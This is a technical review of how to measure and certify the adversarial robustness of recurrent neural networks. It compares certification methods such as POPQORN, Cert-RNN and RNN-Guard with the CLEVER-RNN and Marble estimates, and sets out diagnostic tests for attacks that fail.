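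But the planted perturbations may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The new layer also removes any saturation in the old one, although Zimmermann and colleagues rescale its weights to keep the scores in a similar range. They also skip inputs for which the two groups of points aren't perfectly separated. A network that forgets much of its input might produce nearly identical hidden states for both groups, so the test could leave out the inputs where forgetting matters. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that an attack is weak, but passing it is less conclusive.

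### Ranking inputs

A second, more modest reply is that the inputs on which an attack fails may still be more robust than those on which it succeeds, even if a failure can't certify an input. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) relies on a similar idea. It treats the distance that DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner finds as an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and uses these distances to compare groups of inputs.

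Upper bounds may not preserve the order of the true distances. They preserve it if the attack overestimates every distance by the same factor, and *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* found something close to that. The distances from its attacks had a strong linear correlation with the exact ones across all the datasets, architectures and training methods it tested. The paper suggests using the fitted line to correct the overestimates. DeepFool gave adequate results with very few runs of the network, though it was not the strongest attack tested.

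In a recurrent network, a broken attack can rank inputs correctly too. For example, if the readout is $\tanh(10z)$ and $z$ is the sum of a thousand inputs, the $L_\infty$ radius is $z/1000$. In single precision, the gradient rounds to zero once $z$ is above about 0.9, so FGSM with a budget of 0.06 succeeds when $z = 0.5$ and fails when $z = 2$. The failure is an artefact, since the radius at $z = 2$ is only 0.002, but that input is still the more robust of the two.

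With a gate, FGSM can succeed on the more robust sequence and fail on the less robust one. Suppose that in the first sequence a gate lets through only 1% of each input's effect, and $z = 0.5$. The radius is then 0.05, so FGSM still succeeds. In the second sequence the gate is fully open and $z = 2$. FGSM fails because the gradient is zero, even though the radius is 25 times smaller. LSTMs and GRUs set their gates from the input, so the error in an attack's distances could vary between sequences in this way.

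Experiments on recurrent networks provide only weak evidence. Deka and colleagues' attack on motion recordings succeeded much less often on lying down than on the other activities, but checking whether the network is actually more robust on lying down would require exact distances, as in the image experiments. MIPVerify works on networks built from piecewise linear functions, so it could in principle handle a small unrolled RNN with ReLU units, but not the tanh and sigmoid functions in an LSTM.

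## Measures of robustness that do not rest on failed attacks

A certified lower bound on the robustness radius doesn't depend on any attack. A program bounds how much the network's scores could change if the input changed by up to a given amount. If the current label is guaranteed to keep the highest score, the radius is at least that amount. Other methods give, without proof, an estimate of the radius or a related quantity such as the chance that a random change alters the output.

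Ko and colleagues presented POPQORN in 2019 as the first method to give such proofs for recurrent networks, including LSTMs and GRUs.

### Certifying a network with two steps

Take a plain tanh network that reads two inputs. Let $y_t = U x_t + W h_{t-1} + b$ be the input to the tanh at step $t$, and let $F_j = V_j h_2 + c_j$ be the score for label $j$. The attacker may change each input by up to $\epsilon$ in the $L_p$ norm.

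Everything in this network is linear except the tanh, so POPQORN encloses the tanh between two straight lines. If a unit's input must lie between $l$ and $u$, the program finds slopes and offsets such that

$$\alpha_L (y + \beta_L) \le \tanh(y) \le \alpha_U (y + \beta_U) \qquad (l \le y \le u)$$

To find an upper limit on $F_j$, the program starts at the output and works back. The score is a weighted sum of the units in $h_2$. Where a weight is positive, the program replaces the tanh with its upper line, and where a weight is negative it uses the lower line, because a smaller value there makes the sum larger. This leaves a linear function of $y_2$, and therefore of $x_2$ and $h_1$. The units in $h_1$ are also tanh values, so the program replaces them in the same way, using the signs of their new weights. For any perturbed inputs $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ within the budget, the result is

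$$F_j(x') \le A_1 x'_1 + A_2 x'_2 + d$$

A linear function is easy to maximise. By Hölder's inequality, its largest value within the budget is

$$\gamma_j^U(\epsilon) = A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2 + d + \epsilon\,\big(\|A_1\|_q + \|A_2\|_q\big), \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the original inputs. For an $L_\infty$ budget, $q$ is 1, so each norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Swapping the upper and lower lines gives a lower limit $\gamma_j^L(\epsilon)$.

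If the lower limit for the current label is above the upper limit for every other label, no perturbation within the budget can change the decision. The lines depend on $\epsilon$ because a larger budget widens the range from $l$ to $u$. The program obtains these ranges by applying the same procedure to the earlier steps, then uses a binary search to find the largest $\epsilon$ that meets this condition. A longer sequence only requires more rounds of replacement.

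The certified bound is usually smaller than the true radius, because straight lines fit a curve badly over a wide range. Two parallel lines with the slope of the chord enclose tanh with a gap of 0.03 when the range is −0.5 to 0.5, but with a gap of 0.57 when it is −2 to 2. The gap at one step also widens the range at the next step, where the lines fit even worse. POPQORN also bounds each label's score separately, so it combines the current label's lowest score with a rival's highest, even if no single perturbation can produce both.

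### Why gates need planes

In an LSTM, a gate multiplies another quantity, as in $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and both $v$ and $z$ depend on the input. POPQORN encloses the whole product between two planes of the form $Av + Bz + C$. Enclosing each factor between two lines doesn't help much, because the product of two linear functions is quadratic and the program can't propagate it backward as a linear function. GRUs need planes for the same reason.

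Du, Ji and colleagues prove in *Cert-RNN* (2021) that if one factor of a product can vary over a range of width $w_1$ and the other over a range of width $w_2$, the closest parallel planes around the product are $w_1 w_2/2$ apart. Doubling both ranges therefore makes this slack four times as large. Each LSTM unit has three such products at every step, one for each gate.

POPQORN finds its planes by gradient descent, which is slow. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours to certify 1,000 images for LSTMs with 4 steps, and a day for LSTMs with 14.

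### The certified bounds beside an attack

For twelve networks trained on handwritten digits, Ko and colleagues compared the certified bound with two other figures. One was the size of the perturbation that an adapted Carlini-Wagner attack found, which is an upper bound on the radius. The other was the CLEVER-RNN score, an estimate with no guarantee. The table gives averages per step for two plain RNNs with 64 hidden units.

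| Steps | Norm | Certified | CLEVER-RNN | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $L_\infty$ | 0.022 | 0.110 | 0.296 | 14 |
| 4 | $L_2$ | 0.249 | 1.201 | 1.707 | 7 |
| 4 | $L_1$ | 1.320 | 6.413 | 6.935 | 5 |
| 14 | $L_\infty$ | 0.009 | 0.126 | 0.327 | 38 |
| 14 | $L_2$ | 0.053 | 0.686 | 0.928 | 18 |
| 14 | $L_1$ | 0.158 | 2.602 | 2.115 | 13 |

The gap between certificate and attack becomes two to three times as wide in every norm when the number of steps rises from 4 to 14. LSTMs with 32 units show the same pattern, and their $L_\infty$ ratio rises from 13 to 32.

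In $L_\infty$, the certified bound falls by more than half, while the perturbation that the attack needs grows slightly. The lines lose precision at every step, so the certified bound would probably have fallen even if the radius had stayed the same. The certificates alone therefore don't show that the 14-step network is much more fragile, though it could be if the attack did worse on longer sequences.

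### How CLEVER-RNN estimates the radius

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues developed and Ko and colleagues adapted, is based on how quickly the network's scores change near the input. Let $g(x)$ be the current label's score minus another label's. Suppose that, anywhere within the perturbation budget, the gradient of $g$ with respect to the input at step $t$ has a norm of at most $L_t$. A change of size $\epsilon$ at every step can then lower $g$ by at most $\epsilon(L_1 + \dots + L_m)$, so the other label's score can't overtake the current label's while $\epsilon$ is below $g(x)$ divided by that sum.

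This would be a valid lower bound if the values of $L_t$ were the true maxima, known as local Lipschitz constants. But CLEVER-RNN only estimates them, from gradients at sampled points in a region of size $\epsilon_0$ around the input. The score is

$$\min\left\{ \frac{g(x)}{L_1 + \dots + L_m},\; \epsilon_0 \right\}$$

If the sample misses the steepest point, the estimated $L_t$ is too small and the score is too large. Ko and colleagues' results contain evidence of this. In the $L_1$ norm, the average CLEVER-RNN score is higher than the average size of the attack's perturbations on five of the twelve networks, all with 7 or 14 steps. If both averages cover the same images, CLEVER-RNN gave at least some of them a radius larger than a perturbation that had already fooled the network.

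Goodfellow objects that masked gradients inflate CLEVER's score, and he built his staircase network to show this. The saturated readout $\tanh(10z)$ from earlier, with a thousand inputs summed in $z$ and a radius of 0.002 at $z = 2$, also inflates the score. If CLEVER samples random points with every input changed by up to 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, so $z$ typically moves by only about 0.2, and the computed gradient is zero at practically every sampled point. The estimated steepness is then zero too, and the score is the cap of 0.01, five times the true radius.

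Higher numerical precision wouldn't fix this, because the slopes at the sampled points really are tiny. The steep part of the function is near $z = 0$, where random sampling almost never lands. An attacker can easily get there by lowering all thousand inputs together. So although CLEVER-RNN doesn't rest on a failed attack, it can go wrong on the same networks where gradient attacks fail.

### Bounds for single steps and words

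POPQORN can also certify a single step with the others held fixed. For an LSTM that classifies questions, Ko and colleagues calculated a bound for each word in the space of word vectors. The three words with the smallest bounds included "name" in a question that the network labelled as asking about an entity, and "mountain" in a question about a location. In a drawing of a 4, the bounds were small near the end of the first pen stroke and the start of the second, where a shift would change the digit's shape.

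These examples are plausible, but a certified bound can be small either because the network is sensitive to a step or because the certificate is loose there. A change to an early step passes through more enclosed tanh functions and products before it reaches the output, so its bound should be looser than a late step's. This looseness could explain why early points in Ko and colleagues' pen drawings had smaller bounds than late ones.

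Du, Ji and colleagues' examples of toxic comments make this explanation more likely. In a comment that begins "this is a stupid idea", their certified bound is smallest for "stupid", at 0.0178, as a human reader would expect. But the bound for "this" is almost as small, at 0.0183. The bound for "junk", the twelfth word, is 0.0334, and the bounds keep rising to 0.0564 for the last word, "page". The network may have settled on its label early in the comment, which would make later words matter less. If it forgot early words, however, the true radii should have become smaller towards the end. Attacking each word separately would help to distinguish the network's sensitivity from slack in the certificate, because the size of a successful perturbation doesn't depend on how the certificate encloses the network.

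If no other word lies within the certified distance, a word's certificate is correct but doesn't rule out a single word swap.

### Cert-RNN

Du, Ji and colleagues' method also encloses the nonlinear functions, but it works forwards from the input. It represents the possible values of the hidden state as a zonotope,

$$\alpha_0 + \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

where the vector $\alpha_0$ is the centre and each $e_i$ is an unknown number that all the hidden units share. If two units depend on the same $e_i$, the zonotope preserves that relation. Linear operations keep it exact. Each tanh or product of gates adds a new unknown to cover the gap between the enclosing lines or planes. Du, Ji and colleagues worked out formulas for the planes in advance, with nine cases for the product of a sigmoid and a tanh, so their program doesn't have to search for them by gradient descent.

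They certified single steps in $L_\infty$ and took the smallest bound over the steps in a sequence. The table compares their results with those they obtained from POPQORN on networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Length | POPQORN bound | Cert-RNN bound | POPQORN minutes | Cert-RNN minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RNN, digits | 2 steps | 0.0084 | 0.0157 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Plain RNN, digits | 14 steps | 0.0190 | 0.0270 | 1.44 | 13.44 |
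| LSTM, digits | 1 step | 0.0152 | 0.0187 | 47 | 2.7 |
| LSTM, digits | 4 steps | 0.0093 | 0.0095 | 552 | 29 |
| LSTM, digits | 7 steps | 0.0054 | 0.0056 | 1,523 | 91 |
| Plain RNN, film reviews | About 22 words | 0.0091 | 0.0207 | 1,342 | 40 |
| LSTM, film reviews | About 22 words | – | 0.0080 | – | 2,464 |
| LSTM, web addresses | About 48 characters | – | 0.0097 | – | 9,851 |

The times are probably totals for the 1,000 examples in each test. If 9,851 minutes were the time for a single web address, the whole test would have taken almost 19 years.

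On the LSTMs, Cert-RNN is about 17 to 19 times as fast as POPQORN. Its bound is 23% larger than POPQORN's with one step, but only 2% to 4% larger with four or seven steps. Cert-RNN therefore made it practical to certify longer LSTMs, but it did not make the certificates much tighter. On short plain RNNs, it is slower than POPQORN. Du, Ji and colleagues attribute this to POPQORN running its calculations in parallel.

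Du, Ji and colleagues' explanation for the tighter bounds is doubtful. They write that POPQORN relies on interval arithmetic, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each unit and loses the relations between units. However, POPQORN's derivation carries linear functions all the way back to the inputs. Suppose two hidden units compute the tanh of the same number, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the score is their difference, which is always zero. Intervals would allow a difference of up to 0.92, whereas bounding each tanh above and below by lines parallel to its chord over that range would allow only 0.03. Du, Ji and colleagues also write that POPQORN can't handle changes to all the steps at once, although Ko and colleagues' main experiment did that.

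Comparing certified bounds between networks is risky for the same reason as comparing them between words. Du, Ji and colleagues found that LSTMs with more hidden units had smaller bounds and concluded that larger networks are less robust. But in Ko and colleagues' experiments, the attack needed larger perturbations on larger networks, with $L_\infty$ sizes of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.33 for 4-step LSTMs with 32, 64 and 128 units. The results may differ because the two studies trained different networks, but a larger network also has more functions to enclose, which could lower its certified bound without affecting its radius. Du, Ji and colleagues suggest that errors from enclosing products explain why their LSTMs have smaller bounds than their plain RNNs.

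### Changing one step or all of them

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network can withstand every change to a single step and still be vulnerable to changes at several steps. A one-step certificate does not cover any combination of changes at different positions.

In an extreme case, a one-step certificate can be unlimited even though the network is fragile. For example, a toy network might multiply its first input by its second and change its label when the product exceeds 0.01. If both inputs are 0, changing only one leaves the product at 0, however large the change, but raising both by slightly more than 0.1 changes the label. LSTM gates also multiply quantities, so an LSTM could behave like this for some inputs.

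The difference was smaller on the plain RNNs that Du, Ji and colleagues tested both ways. In the networks with 32 hidden units, allowing changes at every step lowered the average certified bound from 0.0157 to 0.0126 with two steps, and from 0.0270 to 0.0127 with fourteen.

Zhang and colleagues designed RNN-Guard for changes at every step. Such changes widen the range of possible hidden states, which makes the enclosing lines less precise, so RNN-Guard calculates two zonotopes and uses whichever gives the tighter limit for each unit. On an LSTM with 32 units that classified film reviews, using two zonotopes raised the share of reviews certified from 6.80% to 14.81%, with almost no change in running time. For a GRU of the same size, the share rose only from 17.38% to 17.83%. Checking the LSTM on about 4,800 test reviews took 74 seconds, but this covered only one fixed budget and did not include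 a search for the largest budget that could be certified.

Zhang and colleagues also used their certificates in training, by penalising the network for the worst output that the enclosure allowed. The table shows results for the LSTM with 32 units on film reviews, where every coordinate of every word vector can change by up to 0.03. The adaptive attack automatically searches combinations of attack methods, settings and loss functions.

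| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Survived PGD | Survived adaptive attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.24% | 44.70% | 30.32% | 0.41% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 75.95% | 62.14% | 46.89% | 0.65% |
| With Cert-RNN | 74.61% | 36.19% | 23.21% | 0.69% |
| With RNN-Guard | 73.94% | 67.61% | 56.80% | 65.29% |

Failing to certify an input doesn't show that it is vulnerable, though Zhang and colleagues take the low certified figures as evidence that the other defences aren't robust. For the adversarially trained network, the share of robust reviews could be anywhere from 0.65% to 46.89%. RNN-Guard's training makes a network easier to certify with RNN-Guard, so the much higher score for that training partly reflects a better match between network and certificate.

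The last row has a more serious problem. If 65.29% of the reviews are certified, at least that share must survive any attack within the same budget, but only 56.80% survived the adaptive attack. The same contradiction appears in all eight RNN-Guard networks that Zhang and colleagues tested with this attack. On a plain RNN for toxic comments, the certified share is 76.41%, but only 36.56% survived. Either the attack exceeded the budget, the certificates contain an error, or the two results come from different networks or settings. Running each successful perturbation through the network and measuring its size would show whether the attack stayed within the budget. Until someone does this, these certificates are hard to rely on.

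### Marble's probability of an unchanged output

*Marble* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2020) measures the probability that randomly replacing one word leaves the output unchanged, rather than the radius. If the word "that" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability, and two of the three leave the output unchanged, the robustness at that position is 2/3.

The Marble paper remarks in passing that one can estimate an RNN's robustness at an input by analysing why existing attacks, run directly or by transfer, have difficulty with RNNs. Marble instead runs the RNN on its training texts and records the hidden state, the word read and the output at each step. For each recorded step, it replaces the word with random synonyms and counts how often the output stays the same. It then groups the hidden states and stores the average for each group and each set of synonyms. If the states within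 a group differ too much in robustness, it splits the group in two and repeats the process.

The result is a Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states and probabilities for moving between them. For a new text, Marble finds each hidden state's group and looks up that group's stored average. It can also use the transition probabilities to estimate the effect of a changed word several steps later, but the experiments measure only the effect on the output at the changed word.

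Du, Li and colleagues checked these estimates against direct sampling of synonyms on unseen texts. For an LSTM that detects toxic comments, the mean squared error was about 0.01, which with two labels means a typical error of about 0.07 in the probability. The mean squared error was higher for a question classifier, between 0.04 and 0.07. Marble's model also lacked 33% to 45% of the question classifier's transitions on the test set, compared with 8% to 14% for toxic comments.

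The Marble paper also tested whether its estimates could guide an attack. The attack replaced one word with random synonyms, and the table shows how often this changed the label for each way of choosing the word.

| Texts | Average length | Marble's least robust word | Random word | Marble's most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9 words | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Toxic comments | 55 words | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
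| Film reviews | 256 words | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

On the questions, choosing the word with POPQORN gave 14.9% for the least robust word and 10.0% for the most robust. Marble did better, but the comparison covers only 42 questions because POPQORN didn't finish the rest within the 12-hour limit. The test also suits Marble, which had learned from random synonyms of the same kind. POPQORN's bound covers movement in any direction around a word vector, including directions with no synonyms.

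A high score from Marble doesn't give a lower bound on the radius. If a word has 20 equally likely replacements and one of them changes the output, the word's score is 0.95, but an attacker needs only that one replacement. The score is more useful for judging how often ordinary variation in wording would change an answer.

### Guarantees, cost and length

The costs below come from different hardware and different networks, so only large differences mean much.

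| Measure | What the number means | Proof? | Reported cost | Effect of longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | A budget within which no change alters the label | Yes | 53 minutes per nine-word question (LSTM) | Gap to the attack's figure widens, and LSTM runs become impractical |
| Cert-RNN | The same, mostly for one step at a time | Yes | About 2.5 minutes per 22-word review (LSTM) | Time rises steeply, and LSTM bounds shrink |
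| RNN-Guard | Share of inputs certified at a fixed budget, with all steps free to change | Yes, if the conflict with the adaptive attack has another cause | 74 seconds for about 4,800 reviews (LSTM) | More steps free to change at once, so more slack |
| CLEVER-RNN | Estimate of the radius from sampled gradients | No | Not reported separately | $L_1$ scores exceed the attack's figure on most networks with 7 or 14 steps |
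| Marble | Chance that a random synonym leaves the output unchanged | No | 0.03 to 1.07 seconds per text, after building the model | Time grows roughly in line with length |

Measures that change only one word can make long texts look safer than they are. When Du, Li and colleagues replaced one random word, the label changed for 11.7% of the nine-word questions but only 1.7% of the 256-word reviews. The networks and tasks differed, but one word is also a much smaller share of a review than of a question. An attacker who can replace one word in nine could replace 28 words in the review.

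## An estimate for one input, step by step

A brief literature search found no validated method for scoring a recurrent network's robustness on one input from failed or transferred attacks, though such a method may exist. When Du and colleagues proposed Marble in 2020, they described the robustness analysis of recurrent networks as still largely unexplored.

The closest methods have other purposes. *Attack as Defense* compares the effort needed to attack an input with the effort usually needed for ordinary inputs, to detect inputs that someone has already altered. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) calls an input attackable if its smallest successful perturbation is below one threshold and robust if it is above another, then trains a detector to predict these labels for a new network. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies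 the same approach to text. All three depend on the quality of the attack, since a weak attack makes fragile inputs look robust. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) instead measures how much selected neurons change when the input changes, but its score isn't a bound on the radius.

The following procedure combines published tests, most of which come from work on feedforward image classifiers. Nobody appears to have validated the combination on recurrent networks. Its result is an interval,

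$$\beta \le r(x) \le u$$

where $u$ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changed the decision and $\beta$ is a certified lower bound.

### The threat model

The first step is to fix the threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a robustness claim without one is often impossible to falsify, and they ask for the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For an estimate of $r(x)$, the attacker's goal is any change to the label the network predicts, and the attacker knows everything about the network. The capabilities include the norm, the time steps that the attacker may change, and the range of valid values. Robustness to an attacker who sees the inputs only as they arrive needs a separate estimate.

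A recurrent network also starts from an initial hidden state, and the threat model should specify whether the attacker can influence it. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, found that people often underestimate the effect of errors in this state. Such errors matter most in systems that restart the network frequently.

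### The first attacks

To get a first value of $u$ without gradients, the evaluator finds the nearest sequence with a different predicted label and searches along the line towards it, as TSFool does. The evaluator then runs PGD through the unrolled network, using raw scores instead of the cross-entropy, and lowers the budget until the attack fails.

Carlini and colleagues recommend using at least ten random starting points and trying targeted attacks alongside the untargeted one. An untargeted attack usually lowers the current label's score, while a targeted attack raises another label's score, so one can succeed where the other fails. The evaluator keeps the smallest successful perturbation from any attack on this input.

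The interval determines how to interpret a failure at budget $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon < \beta$, no attack could have succeeded. If $\epsilon \ge u$, the attack missed a perturbation that exists. If $\beta \le \epsilon < u$, the network may be robust or the attack may be weak, and diagnostic tests are needed to distinguish the two. The tests are also useful when $\epsilon \ge u$, because a repaired attack may find a perturbation smaller than $u$.

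### Four attacks on the 50-step network

The linear network $s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$ has a known radius of about 0.1005 per step, so we can measure how far an attack's estimate is from the true value. The table compares four attacks on this network. To change the label, an attack has to lower the final state by slightly more than 1.

| Attack | Radius it reports | Fall in the final state at a budget of 0.2 |
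|---|---|---|
| Full gradient, all 50 steps | 0.1005 | 1.99 |
| Last five steps only | 0.244 | 0.82 |
| Transferred, with the right sign on only the last ten steps | 0.325 | 0.62 |
| Last step only | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The second attack could come from code that stops the backward pass after five steps, which is a common way to save memory during training. In the third attack, the surrogate pushes the first 40 steps the wrong way and cancels about half the effect of the last ten. The last attack is Joe and colleagues' Greedy attack.

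All four figures are valid upper bounds, but the last is ten times the true radius. At a budget of 0.2, nearly twice the radius, only the full gradient attack succeeds. Someone who ran only the other three might well conclude that the network is robust at that budget.

### Gradient size at each step

Gong and Poellabauer's plot of WaveRNN's gradients provides a simple test for sequences, which is to compute the size of the gradient separately at each step. In the linear network, the true values fall smoothly from 1 at the last step to 0.0057 at the first. The attack on the last five steps has a derivative of 0.66 at step 46 and exactly zero at step 45, where the true value is 0.59. The Greedy attack's derivative is zero at every step except the last.

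An abrupt drop in the gradient to zero suggests a fault in the attack, which the evaluator can confirm by running the network again with a slightly changed input. Raising the input at step 45 by 0.1 raises the final state by 0.059, although the truncated gradient predicts no change.

A gradient that fades smoothly is harder to interpret, because the network may have forgotten the early inputs or may store them in a saturated state. The evaluator can change the early steps by as much as the budget allows, in both directions, and check whether the scores change. For the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.2, a change of −0.8 to the first input flips the label even though the gradient for that input is tiny. If large changes have no effect, the network has more likely forgotten the early inputs, although an untested pattern of changes might still flip the label.

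### Loss along the attack path

Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each iteration to check that the attack makes fairly steady progress. If the loss never changes, the gradient is probably zero. If it jumps up and down, the step size may be too large or the loss surface too rough.

If the attack is still improving at its last iteration, it stopped too early. For example, PGD with ten iterations and a step size of 0.01 changes each input to the linear network by at most 0.1, half its budget of 0.2. It lowers the final state by 0.995, just short of the required 1, and an eleventh iteration would succeed. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* sets the step size to $2.5\epsilon$ divided by the number of iterations, which is 0.05 here, so the attack would reach the edge of its budget in four iterations.

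Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of iterations to check that the result doesn't change. They say direct attacks on common image datasets usually converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, but they cite a case that needed a million. They give no figures for recurrent networks.

A plot of the loss around the input can show why an attack stops making progress. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a surface full of spikes and local minima. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother but left a local minimum where an attack could still get stuck. For a recurrent network with dropout or other randomness, comparing plots with and without the random choices fixed would separate the effect of the randomness from the shape of the network's own loss.

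### Very large budgets

With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because it could replace the input with a real example of another class. Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attack that still fails is faulty. FGSM on the saturated readout $\tanh(10z)$ at $z = 2$ fails this test, since it returns the original input whatever the perturbation limit.

All four attacks on the linear network pass. Even the Greedy attack succeeds once its budget exceeds 1. Testing with a large budget can therefore reveal that an attack is completely stuck, but not that it searches inefficiently.

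It can also raise a false alarm on a recurrent network. Very large inputs can saturate the tanh units and gates, so an attack may lose its gradient far from the original input even if it worked well nearby. Raising the budget gradually would show where the attack starts to fail. If it succeeds at one budget and fails at a larger one, it has missed a perturbation that works, because the larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

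### Random restarts and random noise

When PGD starts from a random point, every step of the input begins with a random change. The attack on the last five steps can't improve the random changes to the other 45, but those changes sometimes help anyway. At a budget of 0.2, about one start in eight makes up the shortfall, so ten starts have a roughly 73% chance of finding an adversarial input. The Greedy attack would almost never benefit from random starts, because the random changes to the other 49 steps would have to produce 80% of the needed effect.

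Random noise is a cruder test, and Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 draws per input. Suppose the evaluator changes every input to the linear network by 0.2 and picks each sign at random. About 130 of 10,000 draws flip the label, so there are label-flipping changes that all three failed attacks missed.

The noise test works here because only about the last 20 steps have much effect. In the saturated readout, a thousand inputs have equal effect, so random signs mostly cancel. Noise at twice the true radius typically changes $z$ by 0.13, while the attacker needs to change it by 2. A success still proves that an adversarial input exists, but a failure on a long recording is almost no evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion.

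### Attacks without gradients

Carlini and colleagues consider it strong evidence of gradient masking when an attack that only queries the network beats one that uses gradients. They recommend comparing the attacks on each input because averages over a test set can hide individual misses. HopSkipJump, which only queries the network, apparently succeeded against an LSTM on the bone outlines that the gradient-based PGD missed.

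The attacks being compared should use the same norm and budget. If only the query attack succeeds, its perturbation becomes the new $u$. The evaluator can also start PGD from the perturbed input, where the gradient may be usable, and try to shrink the perturbation.

### Automatic indicators of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned several of these checks into six automatic tests:

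- **Unavailable gradients ($I_1$):** the gradient is zero or the program can't compute it.
- **Unstable predictions ($I_2$):** tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by at least 10% on average.
- **Silent success ($I_3$):** the attack passes through an adversarial input but returns a different one that isn't adversarial.
- **Incomplete optimisation ($I_4$):** at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss comes in the last ten iterations.
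- **Transfer failure ($I_5$):** the perturbation fools the surrogate but not the target.
- **Unconstrained attack failure ($I_6$):** the attack fails even without a budget.

For $I_2$, they draw 100 points within a distance of 0.001 and calculate

$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the original input and $L_i$ is the loss at the $i$th point. For $I_4$, they track $\hat L^{(i)}$, the lowest loss the attack has reached by iteration $i$, and calculate

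$$D(x) = \frac{|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-10)}|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of iterations. (Their attack minimises the loss, so lower is better.)

Silent success affected the PGD code in four widely used libraries, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that Wang and colleagues used. If their version had this fault, some of PGD's failures on the bone outlines may have been successes that the program discarded. Checking every point on the path and keeping the best one fixes the fault.

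Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven image defences with flawed evaluations and repaired the attacks. The last column gives the better result from two standard versions of Auto-PGD, which they ran without repairs.

| Defence | Accuracy under original attack | After repair | Under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| Keeping only the largest activations | 67% | 9% | 28% |
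| Random image transformations | 32% | 0% | 12% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial images | 77% | 1% | 3% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | 51% |
| Classifier that can reject images | 75% | 3% | 2% |

Repairing the attacks brought measured robustness below the claimed figure in all seven cases. Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences after others had shown that their evaluations were flawed, so this result doesn't estimate how often evaluations are wrong. Auto-PGD alone broke four of the defences almost completely. The indicators added most in the other three cases, where the network was random, had a rough loss surface or included a step with no useful derivative.

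None of the six indicators fired on two evaluations that Pintor and colleagues considered sound. $I_6$ fired on at least two out of ten images for each of six other defences, and they call the evaluations of those defences unreliable. But they didn't repair those evaluations, and an attack that gets stuck far from an image may still search properly within the original budget.

### What the indicators miss on recurrent networks

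Pintor and colleagues tested models of images, audio and malware, but no recurrent networks. Two of the faulty attacks on the linear network, the attack on the last five steps and the Greedy attack, would pass all six of the paper's indicators, because both have a nonzero gradient somewhere, converge properly and succeed when no budget limits the perturbation. WaveRNN would pass $I_1$ too, because its last 36,000 samples had usable gradients.

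Computing $I_1$ separately for each step would flag both faulty attacks. The large-change test would still be necessary, since an exact zero can also mean that the network doesn't use that step. For text, $I_2$ needs adjusting too. For a malware detector that reads bytes through an embedding, Pintor and colleagues suggest sampling the nearby points in the embedding space and converting them back to bytes. Testing a recurrent text classifier would similarly require converting the points back to words.

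The simpler checks can still prevent embarrassing mistakes. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examined Sabre, a defence whose published accuracy was higher under 100 iterations of PGD than under one step of FGSM. Its developers should have recognised from that result that PGD wasn't working.

But passing a checklist doesn't prove that an attack works. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on theirs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, constructed a counterexample to a popular five-part test, a defence that passed even though its apparent robustness came from masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes measuring the degree of gradient masking instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

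### Repairs and remaining evidence

After each repair, the evaluator reruns the attack and updates $u$. The last column of the table describes what the original failure still indicates about robustness.

| Symptom | Test | Repair | Remaining evidence of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient is zero at every step | Gradient norm ($I_1$) | Use raw scores, or a gentler slope in the backward pass | None |
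| Gradient stops abruptly at some step | Gradient size by step, then rerun with that input changed | Differentiate through the whole sequence | None for the steps it left out |
| Gradient fades towards the start | Large changes to early steps | Use the gradient's sign, or a feedforward surrogate | Some for the early steps, if large changes have no effect |
| Loss is still improving at the end | Twice as many iterations ($I_4$) | More iterations or larger steps | Very little until the rerun |
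| Loss jumps up and down | Loss at nearby points ($I_2$), with randomness fixed | Smaller steps, or an average gradient over nearby points | Very little |
| Adversarial input appears on the path but not at the end | Label at every iteration ($I_3$) | Return the best point | None, since the attack succeeded |
| Attack fails without a budget | Real example of another class ($I_6$) | Different loss or starting point | Little, unless the attack works near the input |
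| Noise or a query attack succeeds where gradients fail | Same input, norm and budget | Start PGD from the successful input | None at that budget |
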